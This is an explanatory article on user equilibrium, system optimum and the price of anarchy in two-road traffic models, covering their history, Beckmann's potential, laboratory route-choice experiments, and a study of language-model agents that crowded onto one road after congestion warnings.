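# User equilibrium, system optimum and the price of anarchy on two-route networks, and what they imply for steering traffic

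## The two-road model

In the two-road model, a stream of drivers travels from one place to another, each choosing between two separate roads. A road tends to get slower as more drivers use it, so each driver's choice affects other people's journeys. When drivers pick the quicker road for themselves, they tend to overfill one of the two, and the group spends more time travelling than it needs to. Economists introduced the model in the 1920s, in a dispute about taxes. Traffic engineers and computer scientists later used the same ideas to forecast which routes drivers take and to work out how much time coordination could save.

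### Roads and travel times

In a stream of N drivers, if x take the short road, the other N − x take the long road. The short road is the one that is quicker when empty, whatever its length in miles. Each road has a travel-time function, which gives the minutes the road takes with a given number of drivers on it. The function is S(x) for the short road with x drivers and L(y) for the long road with y drivers.

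In the survey *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2007) assumes only that these functions are never negative, have no jumps, and never fall as traffic grows. The last condition allows a flat function, which suits a road wide enough that drivers do not slow one another down.

Example A has 6,000 drivers. The short road takes 10 + x/200 minutes with x drivers on it, so it takes 10 minutes when empty, one more for every 200 drivers, and 40 if all 6,000 use it. The long road always takes 30 minutes. Example B has the same drivers and the same short road, but its long road also slows as it fills. It takes 30 + x/200 minutes, which is 30 when empty and 60 with everyone on it. The 6,000 is best read as a rate, such as drivers per hour through a steady morning peak.

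### Drivers as a continuum

Most of the theory treats drivers as a continuous quantity, like water dividing between two pipes. Each driver is a negligible part of the whole, so one driver changing roads does not affect either travel time. Game theorists call such a game nonatomic. This assumption makes the mathematics much easier, because x can take any value between 0 and N and each driver only has to compare the current travel times on the two roads.

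Real traffic consists of whole vehicles, so a driver who switches roads adds one car to the road he joins. In Example A that car adds 1/200 of a minute, or 0.3 seconds, to the travel time on the short road, too little to notice. With few drivers, one car can make a large difference. *Selfish Routing*, Roughgarden's doctoral thesis (2002), uses a commute in which a long wide highway always takes one hour and a short narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it. If drivers form a continuum, everyone ends up on the narrow road and spends an hour there, although an even split would reduce the average to 45 minutes.

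Suppose the commute has only two drivers. If both take the narrow road, each needs an hour, and neither gains by switching. If they take one road each, the driver on the narrow road needs 30 minutes and the other needs 60, but the slower driver gains nothing by switching, because the narrow road would then take an hour too. Both arrangements are stable, but the average time is 60 minutes in the first and 45 in the second. So with whole vehicles there can be several stable outcomes, some better than others, and anyone describing the result of selfish choice has to specify which one they mean.

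The problem shrinks quickly as the number of drivers grows. With 1,000 drivers, the better of the two stable outcomes has 999 of them on the narrow road, and the average time is less than four seconds short of an hour. In the continuum the problem disappears. Roughgarden reports that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved that a stable split always exists and that each road's travel time is the same in every stable split. For thousands of cars, the continuum is a safe simplification.

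### Total travel time, the two splits and their ratio

Total travel time is the sum of all drivers' minutes, in vehicle-minutes:

T(x) = x · S(x) + (N − x) · L(N − x)

The table gives the travel times and the totals for five ways of dividing the 6,000 drivers.

| Drivers on the short road | Short road, minutes (A and B) | Long road in A, minutes | Total in A, vehicle-minutes | Long road in B, minutes | Total in B, vehicle-minutes |
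|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 180,000 | 60 | 360,000 |
| 1,500 | 17.5 | 30 | 161,250 | 52.5 | 262,500 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 30 | 165,000 | 45 | 210,000 |
| 4,500 | 32.5 | 30 | 191,250 | 37.5 | 202,500 |
| 6,000 | 40 | 30 | 240,000 | 30 | 240,000 |

A user equilibrium is a split at which no driver could save time by switching road. If both roads carry traffic, they must take equally long:

S(x_UE) = L(N − x_UE)

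If the short road is no slower than the empty long road even with every driver on it, the equilibrium is for everyone to take the short road. None of the five rows is an equilibrium. With 3,000 drivers on each road in Example A, those on the long road could save five minutes by switching. With 4,500 on the short road, some of them could save time by switching to the long road, so the equilibrium lies between these two rows.

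A selfish driver takes whichever road is quicker for them, given what everyone else does. "Selfish" is a technical term here and implies nothing about the driver's character.

The system optimum is a split that minimises the total travel time of all drivers:

T(x_SO) ≤ T(x) for every x from 0 to N

In the table, Example A has the lowest total travel time with 1,500 drivers on the short road. The true minimum is close to that number and well below the number at which the two roads take equally long. The two splits differ because of the external delay, the time that one more driver on a road adds to everyone else's trip. When 3,000 drivers are on the short road, one more car delays each of them by only 0.3 seconds, but this adds up to 15 minutes, which the driver of that car has no reason to consider.

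The price of anarchy is total travel time at user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum:

price of anarchy = T(x_UE) / T(x_SO)

The price of anarchy cannot be less than 1, since no split has a lower total travel time than the optimum. A value of 1.10 means that drivers who choose their own routes spend 10 per cent more total time on the road than they would under the best possible split.

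### Where the ideas came from

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou introduced the two-road example in 1920, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. It takes up five sentences and includes no numbers or travel times. Two roads lead from A to D, and carts divide between them so that driving is equally troublesome on both. Pigou wrote that moving a few carts off the worse road may "greatly" lessen the trouble of those who stay while adding only slightly to the trouble on the other. A well-chosen tax on the worse road would therefore improve matters.

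McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou used the passage to illustrate a general claim, that competitive industries whose costs rise as they expand produce too much and that the state should tax them even where no firm harms another. Later writers have usually read the passage as the origin of the congestion toll, but traffic was not among the many cases of uncompensated harm, such as London's coal smoke, that Pigou listed elsewhere in the book. The general claim was wrong, as the economist Allyn Young had already objected in 1913, but what Pigou wrote about the roads was right on its own.

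The American economist Frank Knight replied to Pigou in 1924. His *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* gave the example the form that textbooks still use. One road is broad and never congested but badly surfaced, and the other is good but narrow. Trucks fill the narrow road until it is no better than the broad one. Knight argued that this waste occurs because the narrow road has no owner. A private owner would charge for its use, and the most profitable charge would also hold traffic at the level that is best for everyone. Example A is Knight's version, with one road that never slows down. Example B is closer to Pigou's, in which carts that switch roads add a little to the trouble on the road they join.

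Pigou dropped the two roads from the second edition, and economists lost interest in them for thirty years. McDonald suggests that the example came back because a widely used collection of readings reprinted Knight's article in 1952. The example had failed to prove Pigou's point about industry, but it fit traffic very well, because most roads have no private owner who could charge for them and drivers therefore pay nothing for the delay they impose on one another. In 1954 the economist A. A. Walters used the example to argue for charging drivers in congested places, and proposed a special licence for driving in central London during the day. London introduced a similar charge in 2003.

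In 1952 J. G. Wardrop, of Britain's Road Research Board, came to the same problem as an engineer trying to forecast how traffic would divide between old roads and a planned new one. The usual method was to assume a speed for each road and assign every vehicle to the quickest route. But speeds depend on traffic, so moving the traffic changes the speeds the forecast assumed. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, Wardrop proposed two criteria for the division. Under the first, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a lone vehicle on any unused route would take longer. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. These criteria, now known as Wardrop's first and second principles, correspond to the user equilibrium and the system optimum. He thought the first "quite a likely one in practice", because traffic should settle where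 no driver can gain by changing route, and he called the second the most efficient. In the one hypothetical case he worked through, with three routes, the second criterion saved little time over the first.

Wardrop required an unused route to be strictly slower than the routes in use. Under that wording, the commute with the one-hour highway would have no equilibrium, because the narrow road with everyone on it takes exactly as long as the empty highway. Roughgarden and other recent authors therefore allow an unused route to take the same time as the routes in use.

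In 1956 Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten combined the economic and engineering approaches. They began with the two roads, extended the analysis to whole networks with many origins and destinations, and let the number of trips depend on how long the trips take. The name for the loss came much later, from computer science. According to Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish versus Coordinated Routing in Network Games*, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999 for a model of a telecommunications network, and Papadimitriou coined the term "price of anarchy" in 2001. The return to roads came partly from a lunch conversation at Berkeley in the academic year 1999–2000. Roughgarden recalls in the acknowledgements of his thesis that a colleague described a traffic paradox there and Papadimitriou proposed comparing the selfish outcome with the best one.

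### What the model leaves out

The model assumes steady flow, so each road has one travel time, which depends on how many drivers use it and not on when they set out. At a real bottleneck, once cars arrive faster than they can leave, the queue grows for as long as the excess lasts. Drivers who arrive later wait longer, so the road has no single travel time. Wardrop treated this case separately from route choice. In his example, cars reach a fully blocked lane at 500 an hour, travelling at 15 miles per hour, and the tail of the queue moves back at 1.9 miles per hour. The model suits a long peak with stable conditions better than the half-hour in which a jam forms.

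The model assumes fixed demand, so all N drivers travel by car at the same time of day, however slow the roads become. In practice, a road that gets quicker attracts people who used to travel earlier or later, take the train or stay at home, and McDonald cites growing evidence that this latent demand is substantial. A calculation with fixed N therefore probably overstates how much time a better split would save in the long run.

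The model also assumes that all drivers value time equally and care about nothing else when choosing a route. Adding up minutes therefore counts a minute lost by a surgeon on call the same as a minute lost by a tourist, and once there are tolls, the model needs a single rate at which all drivers trade money for minutes. Wardrop knew that the state of the road and the comfort of driving also affect the choice, but he left them out because he saw no easy way to allow for them.

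### Why two roads go a long way

No network can have a higher price of anarchy than two parallel roads can produce with the same family of travel-time functions, however many junctions, origins and destinations it has. The result, which Roughgarden sets out in full, holds for any family that includes the constant functions, such as all straight lines that do not slope downwards. For those straight lines, the maximum is 4/3.

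The reasoning about the two splits also applies to more than two routes, because it compares routes in pairs. A driver thinking about switching compares his route with one alternative at a time, and Wardrop found the optimum for any number of routes by considering what happens when a little traffic moves from one route to another.

The two-road model does not cover routes that share sections. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network with two routes on which every driver needs 90 minutes. Each route has a wide section that always takes an hour and a narrow section that takes 30 minutes with half of the drivers on it and an hour with all of them. A new and very fast link between the midpoints of the two routes lets drivers take both narrow sections and skip the wide ones. All of them do so, and everyone then needs two hours. A new road parallel to two existing ones cannot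 slow drivers down in this way, because drivers move to it only if it saves them time, and the roads they leave get no slower.

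## How traffic settles when drivers choose for themselves

At the user equilibrium the two roads take the same time, and that condition is enough to calculate how the drivers divide between them. The calculation is simplest when travel times rise in a straight line, as in Examples A and B. The short road then takes a1 + b1·x minutes with x drivers on it, and the long road takes a2 + b2·y minutes with y drivers. The constants a1 and a2 are the times on the empty roads, so a1 is smaller than a2. Each extra driver adds b1 minutes to the travel time on the short road or b2 minutes to the travel time on the long one.

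### The equilibrium split

With N drivers in all, a number that traffic engineers call the demand and often write as d, the long road carries N − x. At an equilibrium with traffic on both roads,

a1 + b1·x = a2 + b2·(N − x)

Collecting the terms with x and dividing by b1 + b2 gives the number of drivers on the short road:

x_UE = (a2 − a1 + b2·N) / (b1 + b2)

In Example A the long road never slows down, so b2 is zero and x_UE is 20 divided by 1/200, or 4,000. The other 2,000 drivers take the long road. Everyone travels for 30 minutes, for a total of 180,000 vehicle-minutes. The total would be the same if the short road did not exist and all 6,000 took the long one.

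In Example B the numerator is 20 + 30 = 50 and the denominator is 1/100, so 5,000 drivers take the short road and 1,000 take the long one. Both roads take 35 minutes, for a total of 210,000 vehicle-minutes. The short road still helps here, because without it every driver would need an hour.

The formula holds only when both roads carry traffic. If there are few drivers, it gives a number larger than N, and everyone takes the short road. In both examples this happens with up to 4,000 drivers, at which point the short road takes 30 minutes. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) treats this as the less common case. Usually, either road would be slower than the other if every driver took it, so traffic has to balance between them.

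When demand grows past 4,000, every additional driver in A takes the long road, and the travel time stays at 30 minutes. In B the additional drivers split equally, and the travel time keeps rising, but at half its earlier rate. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, proved a general result for networks with one origin, one destination and straight-line travel times. The equilibrium travel time rises with demand in straight segments, and the slope changes only where drivers start or stop using some route.

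### Beckmann's potential

The formula gives the equilibrium but not the reason traffic would move towards it. Informally, drivers leave the slower road for the quicker one, which slows the quicker road and speeds up the other until both take the same time. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, where they found a single quantity that is lowest exactly when traffic is in equilibrium. Game theorists now call such a quantity a potential.

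For two roads, the potential P(x) is the area under the short road's travel-time curve from 0 to x, plus the area under the long road's curve from 0 to N − x. One way to picture it is to let the drivers join the roads one after another and to write down the travel time each of them finds on joining. In Example A the first driver on the short road finds 10 minutes, the 2,000th finds 20 and the 4,000th finds 30. The potential is the sum of all these times:

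P(x) = 10x + x²/400 + 30·(6,000 − x)

At equilibrium this comes to 140,000, below the total travel time of 180,000, because it leaves out the delay each new driver causes to those who joined earlier.

When one driver moves from the long road to the short one, the potential changes by S(x) − L(N − x), the short road's travel time minus the long road's. This is exactly the change in that driver's own travel time, so a switch that saves the driver three minutes lowers the potential by three. The potential cannot fall forever, and where it is lowest, no driver can save time by switching.

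| Drivers on the short road in Example A | Short road, minutes | Potential | Total travel time, vehicle-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 17.5 | 155,625 | 161,250 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 142,500 | 165,000 |
| 4,000 | 30 | 140,000 | 180,000 |
| 4,500 | 32.5 | 140,625 | 191,250 |
| 6,000 | 40 | 150,000 | 240,000 |

As the number of drivers on the route rises from 3,000 to 4,000, the potential falls while total travel time rises. Each driver who switches saves some time but adds more than that to everyone else's trips. Selfish drivers therefore behave as if they were jointly minimising the potential rather than total travel time.

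The potential also shows that an equilibrium always exists. Travel times have no jumps, so the potential has none either, and a quantity that varies without jumps over a limited range must have a lowest point.

The shape of the potential also implies that every equilibrium has the same travel times. Travel times never fall as a road fills, so the potential's slope, S(x) − L(N − x), never falls as x grows. The curve is therefore bowl-shaped, and its bottom is either a single point or a level stretch. Along a level stretch the slope is zero, so the two roads take equally long. As x grows, the short road's travel time cannot fall and the long road's cannot rise, so they can stay equal only if neither changes.

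More than one split may be an equilibrium. For example, if both roads always take 30 minutes, any division of the drivers is an equilibrium. The split is unique if at least one road slows down with every added driver, as the short road does in both examples. Cominetti and colleagues prove that if the travel time on every road in a network strictly rises with traffic, only one set of traffic volumes is an equilibrium.

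The potential made it possible to compute equilibria for whole cities, because computers are good at finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. According to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004), the work received eight favourable reviews after Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956, but none of the reviewers saw the value of the formulation. Beckmann and his co-authors offered no method of calculation because they thought the computers of the time could not handle the calculations. Researchers took more than a decade to pick up the idea. A solution method that appeared in 1975 later became standard in planning software.

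For the potential to exist, the travel time on each road must depend only on that road's traffic or, if traffic on one road affects another, the effect must be equally strong in both directions. Different types of vehicle must also affect one another equally. If trucks delay cars more than cars delay trucks, there is in general no potential. Boyce and colleagues describe the more general methods that mathematicians developed for such cases from 1979 onwards.

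### Whole vehicles, and what happens when many switch at once

The economist Robert Rosenthal found a version for whole vehicles in 1973. It replaces the areas with sums, S(1) + S(2) + … + S(x) for the short road and the same for the long one. When one driver switches roads, the total of the two sums changes by exactly the change in that driver's travel time, including the delay that the driver's own car causes on the new road. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when it saves them time, each switch lowers the total. There are finitely many ways to assign drivers to the roads, so the switching must stop after a finite number of moves. In Example A it would stop with either 3,999 or 4,000 drivers on the short road.

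Both versions describe drivers who switch roads one at a time or in small groups. Real commuters choose at roughly the same time each morning, mostly without knowing what the others will do. Suppose that 3,000 drivers are on each road in Example A, so the short road takes 25 minutes and the long one 30. If 1,000 drivers move to the short road the next day, traffic reaches equilibrium. If more than 2,000 move, it ends up further from equilibrium than it began. If all 3,000 move, the short road takes 40 minutes and the potential rises from 142,500 to 150,000. If all the drivers then switch to the long road to avoid the delay, and switch back once they learn that the short road was empty, their travel times would alternate between 40 and 30 minutes. The average would be 35 minutes, five minutes longer than at equilibrium.

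Whether traffic settles depends on how many drivers react to the same news and how strongly. The potential function does not describe these reactions, so it cannot be used to tell whether traffic will settle.

### Two-road games in the laboratory

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 students, most of them studying law or economics in Bonn, choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With n users, the main road took 6 + 2n minutes and the side road 12 + 3n. All the students knew about these travel times was that the main road would be quicker if both roads had the same number of users. In each round they earned 40 points minus their travel time, and the experimenters paid out the points in cash at the end. At equilibrium, 12 students would take the main road and 6 the side road, and all would travel for 30 minutes.

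Six groups learnt only the time on the road they had just used, and six others learnt the times on both. The average number on the side road was 5.98 in the first set and 6.06 in the second, and the median was 6 in each of the 12 groups. The groups therefore settled at the equilibrium rather than at the split with the lowest total travel time, which has 7 students on the side road. They had little incentive to do otherwise, because the two splits differ by one minute in a total of 540. Players in some other congestion games have learnt to take turns on the better road.

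The number of students on the side road varied around its average throughout the 200 rounds, with a standard deviation of between 1.5 and 1.9, so in a typical round one of the roads had one or two students too many. By the game's formulas, a standard deviation of 1.8 adds about 0.9 minutes, or roughly 3 per cent, to the average trip of 30 minutes. This is many times more than the students lost by settling at the equilibrium instead of the optimum.

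One likely cause is that any six students can make up the equilibrium group on the side road, and nothing in the game determines which six. Selten and colleagues considered whether the students were choosing at random, each with the same 68 per cent chance of taking the main road, which is also a game-theoretic equilibrium. They rejected this explanation because it would have produced larger fluctuations and 72 per cent more road changes than they observed.

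Showing students the travel times on both roads helped a little. The standard deviation fell from 1.78 to 1.67, the average number of students changing roads per round fell from 4.8 to 4.3, and earnings rose. Students who learn only their own travel time have to try the other road now and then to find out how long it takes. Most students who saw both times kept switching even though they didn't need to check.

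In every group, the students who changed roads more often tended to earn less. The students also differed in what made them switch. Selten and colleagues classed 44 per cent as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad round. Another 14 per cent were contrary responders, who tended to leave after a good round, presumably because they expected others to crowd in. The remaining 42 per cent fitted neither description, and four students never changed road. The mixture is useful because a group of only direct responders would risk the swings described for Example A. It may also arise by itself. In a simulation, identical players who gradually favoured whatever had earned them most developed different habits, and the simulated groups closely resembled the real ones.

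Experiments at Tianjin University produced the same result as in Bonn, with different roads. In *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023) ran five versions of a two-road game with groups of 16 students, for 50 to 99 rounds each, and always reported the travel times on both roads. The average split was within about 0.2 drivers of the equilibrium in all five versions, and the standard deviation was again between 1.5 and 2.

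Their data on individual switching help to explain why the groups fluctuated around the equilibrium without large swings. In one version, the roads took 10 + 4n and 24 + 6n minutes with n drivers on them, so the equilibrium was 11 drivers on the first and 5 on the second. With 9 and 7 drivers, the second road was 20 minutes slower. About 48 per cent of the students on it then switched, as did 12 per cent of those on the first road. On average, that moves 3.4 students to the first road and 1.1 to the second, a net shift of 2.3, where a shift of 2 would restore the equilibrium. Many people stayed put after a bad round, which Qi and colleagues call inertia, and this kept the group from overshooting by much. Chance variation in who moved was enough to keep the numbers fluctuating.

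The students were also more reluctant to leave the first road than the second. When the first road was 20 minutes slower, only 27 per cent of its users switched. Qi and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one explanation, because each extra driver adds more time to the second road and its travel times vary more.

More useful feedback can reduce the fluctuations further. In *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, Helbing, Schönhof and Kern told some players what they would have earned on the other road, including the effect of their own arrival. In this nine-player game, players on both roads earn 10 points at the equilibrium. A player who sees only that may switch out of curiosity or in hope of earning more, but one who also sees that they would have earned 4 or 6 points by switching has a reason to stay. Compared with telling players only their own payoff, this feedback raised average earnings three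 times as much as reporting the payoffs on both roads did. In the main comparison, the same nine people went through the kinds of feedback in sequence, 500 rounds of each, so practice may account for part of the gain, although Helbing and colleagues checked the pattern with other groups.

Even then the group did not settle completely. Calm spells ended when one player changed road and several others, usually too many, reacted. These spells grew longer over hundreds of rounds, but real drivers may never get that much practice under stable conditions, because a commuter makes about 200 trips to work a year and roads and traffic change in the meantime.

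How many people receive the information also matters. *Route choice in the presence of a toll road* (Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg, 2014) reports three experiments with 108 people each, in groups of 18 and over 50 rounds. One road cost each driver 3 cents per person on it, and the other cost 30 cents plus 1 cent per person on it, so the equilibrium again had 12 people on the first road. Across the experiments, the average number there rose from 10.9 in the first ten rounds to 11.6 in the last ten. The standard deviation was 2.17 in the basic game. It fell to 1.75 when all the players could see how many people intended to take each road and then revise their own choice. When they had to pay 6 cents to see this, only two or three people did so in a typical round, and the standard deviation fell to 1.44. A few informed people can switch to the cheaper road, but when all 18 are informed, each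 has to guess how the other 17 will react.

Navigation apps give a large share of drivers much the same information at the same time. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated individual cars on a small network, including cases in which an added link slows everyone down. Traffic settled at the user equilibrium whether the simulated drivers relied on their own past trips or on forecasts like an app's. These drivers were programmed to look for the quickest route, but real people also have other reasons for choosing a road and often accept one that is slightly slower.

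### Fifty language-model agents on two identical roads

Software agents may soon choose routes for people in ways that nobody has programmed in detail. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how agents based on one language model choose between two identical roads. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80·n/N minutes. An equal split, in which everyone travels for 60 minutes, is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. If nearly all of the commuters choose the same road, that road takes close to 100 minutes.

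Each of the 50 agents was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In every round an agent received the rules, its own road and travel time on the last five days, and that day's traffic message, and it had to choose a road. The instructions asked all the agents to consider how other drivers might react. There were four versions of the message:

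- no report at all;
- yesterday's travel times on both roads;
- a tip, which named the road that had been less crowded the day before;
- the same tip with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so that the road might become congested.

Ezaki and his co-authors ran each version ten times, for 60 rounds. They later put two of the messages to groups of 20 people.

| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Agents' average time, minutes | People choosing that road | People's average time, minutes |
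|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 96 | not tested | not tested |
| Yesterday's times | 69% | 71 | 51% | 62.0 |
| Tip | 54% | 64 | not tested | not tested |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 95 | 51% | 61.8 |

Travel time is lowest when about half of the drivers choose the road that was emptier the day before. Without a report, nearly all the agents chose that road, so the crowd changed roads every morning, producing the alternating pattern described for Example A. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the 21 on the other road stayed, turning an almost even split into 48 to 2 in one day. With the warning, almost no agent chose the emptier road, so the crowd stayed where it was. Always switching and never switching lead to nearly the same travel times because both put almost everyone on one road at a time.

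The tip alone brought the agents close to an even split. Adding one sentence raised their average travel time by about 30 minutes, with an increase in all ten pairs of runs. Each agent probably avoided the recommended road because it expected the others to rush there. In one run examined in detail, 89 per cent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons are text that the model generated and may not describe what produced the choices, but they fit the pattern.

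The crowded state is not a user equilibrium, because an agent on the crowded road could save almost 69 minutes by switching. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that moved to the other road would be the fourth driver there and would take 26.4 minutes. At the equilibrium, with 25 agents on each road, switching would lengthen an agent's trip from 60 minutes to 61.6. In the crowded state, any switch to the emptier road would also have lowered the potential. The agents could switch in every round but hardly ever did, and those that ended up on the emptier road went back to the crowded one the next day. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to round 100, none of the ten groups left the crowded state.

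These agents kept to the slower road, so they were not selfish drivers in the technical sense. Their 95-minute travel times therefore do not measure the price of anarchy, which is exactly 1 on two identical roads.

The agents were responding to the current message, not just acting out of habit. When yesterday's travel times replaced the warning in round 31, nearly all the agents switched at once to the emptier road and crowded it. After a few rounds they spread out, and their average time fell to about 70 minutes. Warning a few of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 in which the others received yesterday's times, the average was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. The agents with the travel times chose the emptier road too often and the warned agents hardly ever chose it, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Knorr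 and colleagues saw a similar effect among people, where a message can help most when only a few receive it.

The full freeze did not appear in every model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but their average times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, froze at its default reasoning setting even when given the tip without the warning, and averaged about 92 minutes. So better reasoning does not reliably prevent the problem. A plausible cause is that all the agents reason alike, so they make the same wrong prediction about what the others will do, and the error grows as they become more confident.

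### People, and people among agents

Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online for the all-human groups and paid each £4.50 plus up to £2 for short travel times. They played 40 rounds in 12 groups of 20. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. All 12 groups stayed near an even split. The people averaged 62 minutes in both conditions, while groups of 20 agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

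Some participants nearly always took the emptier road and others nearly always avoided it, and most kept to their tendency from the first half of the game to the second. Their choices were therefore not random, although twenty people who each tossed a coin would also average 62 minutes. Among those who saw the warning, 38 said afterwards that they usually took the faster-looking road and 47 that they usually took the other one. This mixture is similar to that of the direct and contrary responders in Bonn, and it probably helps a lot to keep the roads balanced. The agents varied much less. Of 100 agents that received the warning, 98 took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds.

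For human drivers, the experiment supports the older laboratory finding that groups come close to equilibrium on average. It gives no reason to think that a congestion warning on the radio would keep commuters on the wrong road. However, it does not rule out that warnings affect people, because no human group received the tip without the warning, and six groups per message are too few to establish that the two messages had equal effects. Because the roads were identical, the game also does not show how much time people lose by overfilling a short road. Unlike most people who drive to work, the participants learnt their travel time at once and had no habits or appointments.

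Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and AI agents in 24 groups of 20, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many. The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people increasingly took it.

| Agents in the group of 20 | People choosing the recommended road | People's average time, minutes | Agents' average time, minutes | Group average, minutes |
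|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With up to ten agents, the people could make up for the agents' behaviour, and the group as a whole stayed near the equilibrium. With 15 agents, they no longer could. If all 15 agents take one road, the five people do best by taking the other, which gives 80 minutes on the first road and 40 on the second. The groups came close to this outcome, which was not an equilibrium because the agents could have saved time by switching roads.

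The participants did not need to understand the agents to shift towards the emptier road. Asked at the end how many of the players had been AI, they guessed between 63 and 69 per cent on average, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75. They only had to notice which road was usually quicker, and most stayed on a road after a fast day and left it after a slow one. This is the selfish switching that the potential describes, and in the mixed groups the people did nearly all of it. Groups with more people generally filled up first during recruitment, so differences between the groups may partly reflect who signed up early. Within the groups with 10 and 15 agents, however, the people's shift towards the emptier road grew over the rounds.

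With 15 agents, the group averaged 71 minutes, far less than the 96 minutes of a group made up entirely of agents, but the agents took nearly twice as long as the people. Of the 240 people in the mixed groups, 129 averaged less than the 60 minutes of an even split, while none of the agents did. If each agent had been choosing a road for a commuter, the commuters who delegated the choice would have spent the extra time in traffic.

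## The split that minimises total travel time, and how many drivers must move

At the user equilibrium of Example A, 4,000 drivers use the short road and everyone travels for 30 minutes. If one of the 4,000 moves to the long road, that driver's trip still takes 30 minutes, but the drivers who stay on the short road save 20 minutes in total. A selfish driver has no reason to make this move. The system optimum is the split at which no further move would reduce total travel time.

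### External delay

When one more driver joins a road that already carries x drivers, total travel time grows for two reasons. The newcomer spends t(x) minutes on the road, where t is its travel-time function. The extra car also slows the road by t'(x) minutes, where t' is the slope of that function, and each of the x drivers already there loses that much. Economists call the sum the marginal cost of the trip:

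marginal cost = t(x) + x · t'(x)

Selfish drivers count only t(x) and ignore the external delay, x · t'(x). Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, call the external delay the "conscientious" term and show that the best split differs from the selfish one essentially only because it takes this delay into account.

On a road that takes a + b·x minutes, the slope is b, so the external delay is b·x. This is also how much longer the trip takes than it would on an empty road. A driver who loses 20 minutes to congestion there therefore delays the other drivers by 20 minutes in total.

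On real roads the external delay is often larger. Planners commonly use a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964, in which the delay grows with a power of the traffic, usually the fourth. With a fourth power, the external delay is four times the driver's own congestion delay.

Selfish drivers will switch roads to save a little time even when this delays others by much more in total. In Example A, the short road takes 29 minutes when 3,800 drivers use it. A driver who switches to it from the long road saves one minute but adds a total of 19 minutes to other people's trips.

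### The optimum as an equilibrium with changed costs

Moving a driver from the short road to the long one lowers total travel time whenever the marginal cost is higher on the short road. At the optimum, no move in either direction helps, so if both roads carry traffic their marginal costs must be equal. With y = N − x drivers on the long road:

S(x) + x · S'(x) = L(y) + y · L'(y)

This is the user equilibrium condition with marginal cost in place of travel time. If drivers counted the external delay as part of their own trip, their selfish choices would lead to the system optimum, and a toll equal to the external delay is one way to make them count it. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives the general rule, which mirrors Wardrop's first principle: every route in use has the same marginal cost, and no other route has a lower one.

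The table gives the travel time and the external delay, in minutes, at both splits in the two examples.

| Split | Drivers on the short road | Short road: time + external delay | Long road: time + external delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, equilibrium | 4,000 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| A, optimum | 2,000 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| B, equilibrium | 5,000 | 35 + 25 = 60 | 35 + 5 = 40 |
| B, optimum | 4,000 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 |

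Because of this correspondence, software that finds equilibria can also find the optimum if the user replaces each travel-time function with the marginal cost. Boyles and his co-authors show that, conversely, the equilibrium is the optimum of an imaginary network in which each road takes the average of the times its drivers would find if they joined one after another. In Example A, the short road would then take 10 + x/400 minutes, and total travel time would be lowest with 4,000 drivers on it, the same number as in the equilibrium of the real roads.

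Equal marginal costs reliably identify the optimum only if each road's marginal cost never falls as its traffic increases. Travel times that rise linearly with traffic meet this condition, and so does the Bureau of Public Roads formula with a fourth power. A road that slows sharply at first and then levels off may not meet it. Stier-Moses points out that equal marginal costs may then mark only a local optimum, which small shifts of traffic cannot improve but a large shift could.

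### How many drivers have to move

With straight-line travel times, the marginal costs are a1 + 2·b1·x on the short road and a2 + 2·b2·(N − x) on the long one. Setting them equal gives the number of drivers on the short road at the optimum:

x_SO = (a2 − a1 + 2·b2·N) / (2·(b1 + b2))

Subtracting this from the equilibrium number, x_UE, gives the number of drivers who have to move from the short road to the long one:

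drivers to move = (a2 − a1) / (2·(b1 + b2))

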